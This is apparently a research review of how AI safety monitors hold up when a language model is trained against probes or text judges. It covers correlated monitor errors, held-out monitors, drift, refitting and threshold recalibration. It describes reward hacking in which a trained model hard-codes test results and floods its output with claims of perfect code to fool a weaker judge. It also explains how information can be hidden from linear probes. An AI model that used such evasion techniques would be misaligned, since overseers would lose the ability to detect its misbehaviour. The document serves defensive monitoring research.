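No published study appears to have used a probe to filter a fixed dataset once, trained a model on the rest and tested the same probe on that model. The blind spot that such filtering might leave is therefore still a theoretical prediction. Fel and colleagues included a filter in the number puzzle, but it ran before every update, removing attempts that opened the prohibited file. It prevented the cheating in only one of three runs, and it is weak evidence about a probe that runs once before training.

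Wehner and Fritz's DPO experiment is closer to filtering, because their probe scored a fixed set of replies before training began. The probe still worked after training, which is mildly reassuring because labelling puts more pressure on a probe than filtering does. But their probe compared the replies in every pair, whereas a filter leaves the examples that the probe misses in the training data. This result therefore doesn't rule out a problem caused by those examples.

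A direct test would compare four models, trained on data filtered by the probe, data filtered by a text judge, data with examples removed at random, and the full dataset. Researchers would then apply the original probe to all four, using both fixed text and each model's own replies. Without the other three models for comparison, a drop of 0.05 in AUROC on the probe-filtered model would be hard to interpret, because Duan found drops at least that large in 43% of cases after LoRA fine-tuning that involved no probe.

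The test would also need many replies. If a model trained on filtered data misbehaves in 10 of every 10,000 replies, researchers would need about 100,000 replies to collect 100 bad ones, enough to estimate the share of bad replies the probe catches to within roughly 10 percentage points. They could use fewer replies if they chose prompts that often provoke misbehaviour. They could also add to the original data a known kind of harmful example that the probe misses, then check whether the trained model learns that harm and whether the probe still misses it.

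## Monitors kept in reserve or refitted after training

A developer who has used a probe in training can check the result with a monitor kept in reserve, or can refit the old probe. A reserved monitor should be independent of the training signal in three ways. The developer should build it from separate labelled data, so that it doesn't learn the same labelling errors. It should read a different layer or use a different method, such as a text judge instead of a probe. And the developer should base no decision on it before the final test. That rules out using it for rewards or filters and, less obviously, for setting the learning rate, stopping a run or picking which checkpoint to release.

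Using separate data and methods for two monitors is meant to ensure that they miss different kinds of misbehaviour and that training against one leaves the other working. Two monitors can have the first property without the second, so a developer has to test for both.

### Different monitors with the same mistakes

If two monitors miss shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the bad cases, and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the share that both miss is

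$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, used this formula to study pairs of models judging the same true and false claims. They found an average error correlation of 0.28 for probes on different models. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of bad cases. With that correlation, both would miss 3.5% of bad cases, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. The second monitor would then catch about 65% of what the first one misses, rather than the 90% it would catch if their errors were independent.

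Choosing probes from different model families helped only slightly. It lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose slightly. In the example above, the same drop in correlation would cut the joint misses from 4.2% to 3.3%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and halving one monitor's miss rate would cut them to 2.9%, so improving one monitor's accuracy can help more than drawing monitors from different model families.

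Text judges have the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Leading models from different companies shared about as many errors as models from the same company. Errors by a leading model and a small open one had a correlation of only 0.07, but the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time.

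Earlier work also found that errors become more alike as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) adds that even an unusual architecture such as Mamba may not provide enough diversity. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared errors between models from the same developer, which Hossain and colleagues did not.

A probe and a text judge may also depend on the same cues. In *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, removing text that gave the behaviour away, such as system prompts or written reasoning, lowered the probes' AUROC by 0.08 to 0.38. A model that stopped writing such text could escape both monitors. Reading a different layer may not protect a monitor either. When Fel and colleagues trained against a harmfulness probe at layer 19 and let gradients flow through it, the original probes lost accuracy from about layer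 6 onward, because the gradient changed the earlier layers too.

### Training against one monitor and testing the others

In July 2026, researchers at Aether tested whether training against one monitor makes others less effective. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B on short coding tasks scored only by a test the model could see, so it could cheat by hard-coding the expected result. Models that did not cheat solved only about 60% of the tasks, so cheating could raise the pass rate. The reward was 1 for passing the test and 0 for failing it, minus a penalty based on one monitor's suspicion score, which ran from 0 to 1. In many runs, a suspicion score of 1 cancelled the whole reward for passing.

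The study used six monitors. Four were text judges based on two models, Claude Haiku 3, which had an AUROC of 0.9 before training, and the stronger DeepSeek-chat, which had 0.99. Each had one version that read only the output and another that also read the chain of thought. The other two monitors were linear probes, one trained on solutions to the same problems and one on different data. The researchers trained the model against one monitor at a time and tracked all six.

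The probes read the trained model's text through a frozen copy of the original model, so the study shows how changes in text affect monitors, but not what happens when a model's activations change.

To measure degradation, the researchers used $d'$ ("d-prime"), the number of standard deviations between the average scores of cheating and honest answers:

$$d'=\frac{\mu_{\text{cheat}}-\mu_{\text{honest}}}{\sigma}$$

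Here $\sigma$ is the typical spread of scores within each group. If the scores in both groups are normally distributed with the same spread, the AUROC is $\Phi(d'/\sqrt2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. When AUROC is close to 1, $d'$ shows changes more clearly. For example, a fall in $d'$ from 4 to 3 lowers AUROC only from 0.998 to 0.983.

The table shows how $d'$ separates evasion from degradation. It assumes a spread of 0.1 and an alarm threshold of 0.65.

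| Monitor | Average score, cheating | Average score, honest | $d'$ | Cheating flagged | Honest flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.8 | 0.5 | 3 | 93% | 7% |
| Evaded | 0.5 | 0.2 | 3 | 7% | under 0.1% |
| Degraded | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1 | 93% | 69% |
| Evaded and degraded | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 7% | 7% |

Lowering the threshold to 0.35 fully repairs the evaded monitor, but no threshold repairs the degraded one. Raising the threshold to 0.85 brings the degraded monitor's false alarms back down to 7%, but it then catches only 31% of the cheating.

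In Aether's runs, DeepSeek-chat was very hard for the model to evade. The model did learn to evade Haiku 3, and the evasion it learned against one version of that judge largely worked against the other. Training against text judges also mildly lowered the probes' suspicion scores for cheating. Training against probes seemed to lower the text judges' scores less often.

The results for degradation were harder to anticipate, and the researchers say they could not have predicted even the direction of the effects between probes and judges. Training against a probe lowered $d'$ considerably for all four text judges, perhaps by more than for the other probe. Training against the weaker judge lowered $d'$ for the probes, while training against the stronger judge improved most of the other monitors.

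A monitor can degrade because honest answers start to look like cheating. In one run against Haiku 3, the model learned to write hundreds of times that its code was perfect, which completely fooled the weaker judge. DeepSeek-chat still gave the cheating answers high scores, but it now scored the honest answers high too because they contained the same boasts. For the version that also read the chain of thought, $d'$ fell from 3.75 to 1.25, equivalent to an AUROC drop from 0.996 to 0.810. The probes could no longer separate the two groups at all.

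These results come from a few dozen runs of one model in one environment, and the error bars are wide. The stronger judge was seldom fooled, and when it was, it often just gave a score of 0.9 instead of 1, so there is little evidence about what happens when a strong monitor fails. Reserved monitors seem to be evaded more often than degraded, which would make new thresholds a useful remedy, but the researchers are unsure how seriously to take this. The study does show that keeping a monitor out of training is not enough to protect it.

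### Drift without pressure

Most of Aether's monitors also became slightly worse in control runs without a monitor penalty, probably because the model cheated more as training continued. *The Obfuscation Atlas*, which introduced the coding tasks, similarly reports that activations drift during reinforcement learning with or without a detector penalty.

Ordinary fine-tuning can have a larger effect. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight chat models on five harmless datasets, producing 138 versions. They applied each original model's harmfulness probes, unchanged, to its fine-tuned versions at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the chat template, just before the answer begins. In 84 versions, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage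 points. The table shows the probes' results.

| Probe position | Harmful requests missed where refusals weakened | Lowest AUROC in any version | $d'$ kept where refusals weakened | $d'$ kept elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of request | at most 3% | 0.9987 | 103% | 101% |
| End of template | 39% | 0.981 | 38% | 87% |

All the percentages except the 3% are medians. Nobody had used either probe in training, yet the one at the end of the template missed a large share of harmful requests at its old threshold. A developer who had filtered the data with that probe would naturally have blamed the filter for the misses.

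The two probes probably measure different things. In the original models, the probe at the end of the template also flagged 47% to 83% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, so it seems to respond partly to how likely the model is to refuse. Its lower scores after fine-tuning may correctly indicate that the model is about to comply. This makes it a good indicator of weakened refusals but a poor detector of harmful requests.

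The results at the end of the request are near-perfect partly because the harmful and harmless requests in the test data came from different sources. On requests from other collections, the probe kept a median of 84% of its separation where refusals had weakened.

Some probes drift less. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models and applied them to chat and reasoning models built from those bases. On the main test, AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027, although the direction from safe to unsafe prompts had turned by 17° to 35°. If rotation by an angle $\theta$ were the only cause of loss, a probe would keep a fraction $\cos\theta$ of the available separation, or 82% to 86% for the reasoning models. The probes kept 88% to 98%, so part of the rotation apparently didn't affect what they measure.

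A baseline model trained without the signal shows how much of the fall in a probe's $d'$ is ordinary drift. Suppose $d'$ falls from 3.0 to 2.0 in the model trained with the probe, and from 3.0 to 2.4 in the baseline. Using the probe then accounts for only 0.4 of the 1.0 drop. One baseline run may not be enough. When Cao and colleagues trained three versions of each model on each dataset, changing only the random seed, rates of harmful compliance differed by up to 26 percentage points between versions.

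### Refitting and the need for new labels

The easiest way to refit a probe is to run the old labelled texts through the trained model and fit a new probe to the resulting activations. This needs no new labels, but it misses any wording the model has learned since, which mattered a lot in Aether's runs.

To cover new wording, the developer has to collect and label the trained model's own replies. Suppose 100 of 1,000 replies are bad, and a text judge labels 40 of the bad ones as good because the model has disguised them. A probe refitted on these labels will learn to treat disguised replies as good. If the same judge labels the test set, the probe may score nearly perfectly while missing 40% of the bad replies.

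The labels therefore have to come from a source that the training did not teach the model to fool. For code, that could be hidden tests that hard-coded answers fail. For other tasks, it will often be careful human review, which is expensive. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small trusted set to estimate how accurate the judges are and which mistakes they share. A developer could also use such a set to check the labels before refitting the monitor.

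Refitting a monitor may recover only part of the lost separation. In Cao and colleagues' models with weakened refusals, a new linear probe at the end of the template achieved 67% of the original separation, compared with 38% for the old probe.

### What a refitted probe can rule out

Fel and colleagues distinguish five levels of monitoring, according to how much of the original monitor has to change before it works again.

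| Level | Monitor | What success shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The original linear probe | The old monitor still works |
| 2 | A new linear probe at the same layer | The information is still linearly readable there |
| 3 | A new nonlinear probe at the same layer | The information is still there in some form |
| 4 | A probe at another layer | The information is readable elsewhere in the model |
| 5 | A separate model that reads the text | The text itself gives the behaviour away |

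Aether's monitors all belong to the fifth level, including the probes, because they read a frozen copy instead of the trained model.

If a new linear probe succeeds, the concept is still present in that layer after training, in a form that linear probes can detect. That is reassuring, but it does not show that the old probe would have raised an alarm or that the model uses the information. If the developer tested the new probe only on old texts, it may miss new kinds of misbehaviour.

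If a new linear probe fails, the information may still be present in nonlinear form. Suppose an unwanted feature $u$ and an ordinary feature $c$ are independent and each equal +1 or −1 with equal probability. If a layer stores $c$ and the product $uc$, then $u$ can be recovered by multiplying them, since $c\times uc=u$. But both stored numbers average zero whether $u$ is +1 or −1, so no linear probe can recover $u$.

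Fel and colleagues produced a code of this kind in a small artificial network. During training, they repeatedly located the direction that carried an unwanted input and removed it from the activations. When they removed it every 20 steps or less often, the network rebuilt a linear encoding between removals, and a linear probe explained at least 90% of the variation in the input. With removals every ten steps or more often, a linear probe explained at most 1.4%, but a nonlinear probe explained 99%, and the network still used the input almost as well as possible.

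This lends some support to Neel Nanda's concern that frequent refitting could make a concept unreadable to simple probes. But the evidence comes from a single run of a toy network, and removing a direction is harsher than penalizing a probe's score. In the harmfulness experiments, nonlinear probes found little that new linear probes missed.

Checking other layers can also help. In the image model, linear probes could no longer detect bird backgrounds at one layer but could detect them again within two layers. Even if probes failed at several levels, that would not prove a concept is gone, because a model might spread it across many layers or tokens. Fel and colleagues do not claim that their list of ways to escape a monitor is complete.

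### Recalibrating the threshold

Setting a new threshold takes less work than training a new probe. The developer scores replies known to be harmless and sets the threshold so that, for example, only 5% of them exceed it. This works well when all scores have fallen together, as they did for the frozen probe in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*.

A monitor's false-alarm rate can't be set precisely with a small sample of prompts. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) describes thresholds set on 100 harmless prompts with a target of 5% false alarms. On new harmless prompts, the rate was between 4% and 9%. For a service that handles a million harmless requests a day, that range means 40,000 to 90,000 false alarms. With 2,000 prompts, the standard error of the rate would be about half a percentage point.

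The sample also has to resemble what the monitor will read. Tsatsos set thresholds that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in one collection, but the same thresholds caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in another. Harmless examples can't be used to measure how much misbehaviour the monitor catches. In the degraded example above, a developer who looked only at false alarms would see them return to 7% and might not notice that the monitor now misses 69% of the cheating. Measuring how much it misses requires trustworthy examples of bad replies, as refitting does.

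### How often to consult a reserved monitor

In Aether's runs, monitors that degraded usually did so gradually, so a few checks during training could expose a problem while the monitor still works. A single check at the end might come too late. But if the developer acts on a check's result, for example by going back to an earlier checkpoint, they are starting to select the model using the monitor.

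Suppose 20 checkpoints all misbehave in 5% of their replies, and a perfect monitor checks 200 replies from each. It will raise an average of ten alarms per checkpoint, but by chance the checkpoint with the fewest will typically have about five. A developer who chose that checkpoint would estimate its rate of misbehaviour at about 2.5%, half the true figure. Testing that checkpoint again on new replies would correct the error.

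If some checkpoints misbehave in ways the monitor misses, choosing the checkpoint with the fewest alarms favours those checkpoints. Running the same monitor on new replies will not reveal the problem, however many there are.

One solution is to use one monitor regularly, treating it as part of training, and keep another unused until the final test. If the model fails that test and the developer retrains until a version passes, the second monitor has also been used to select the model, so a pass is weaker evidence than it would have been the first time.
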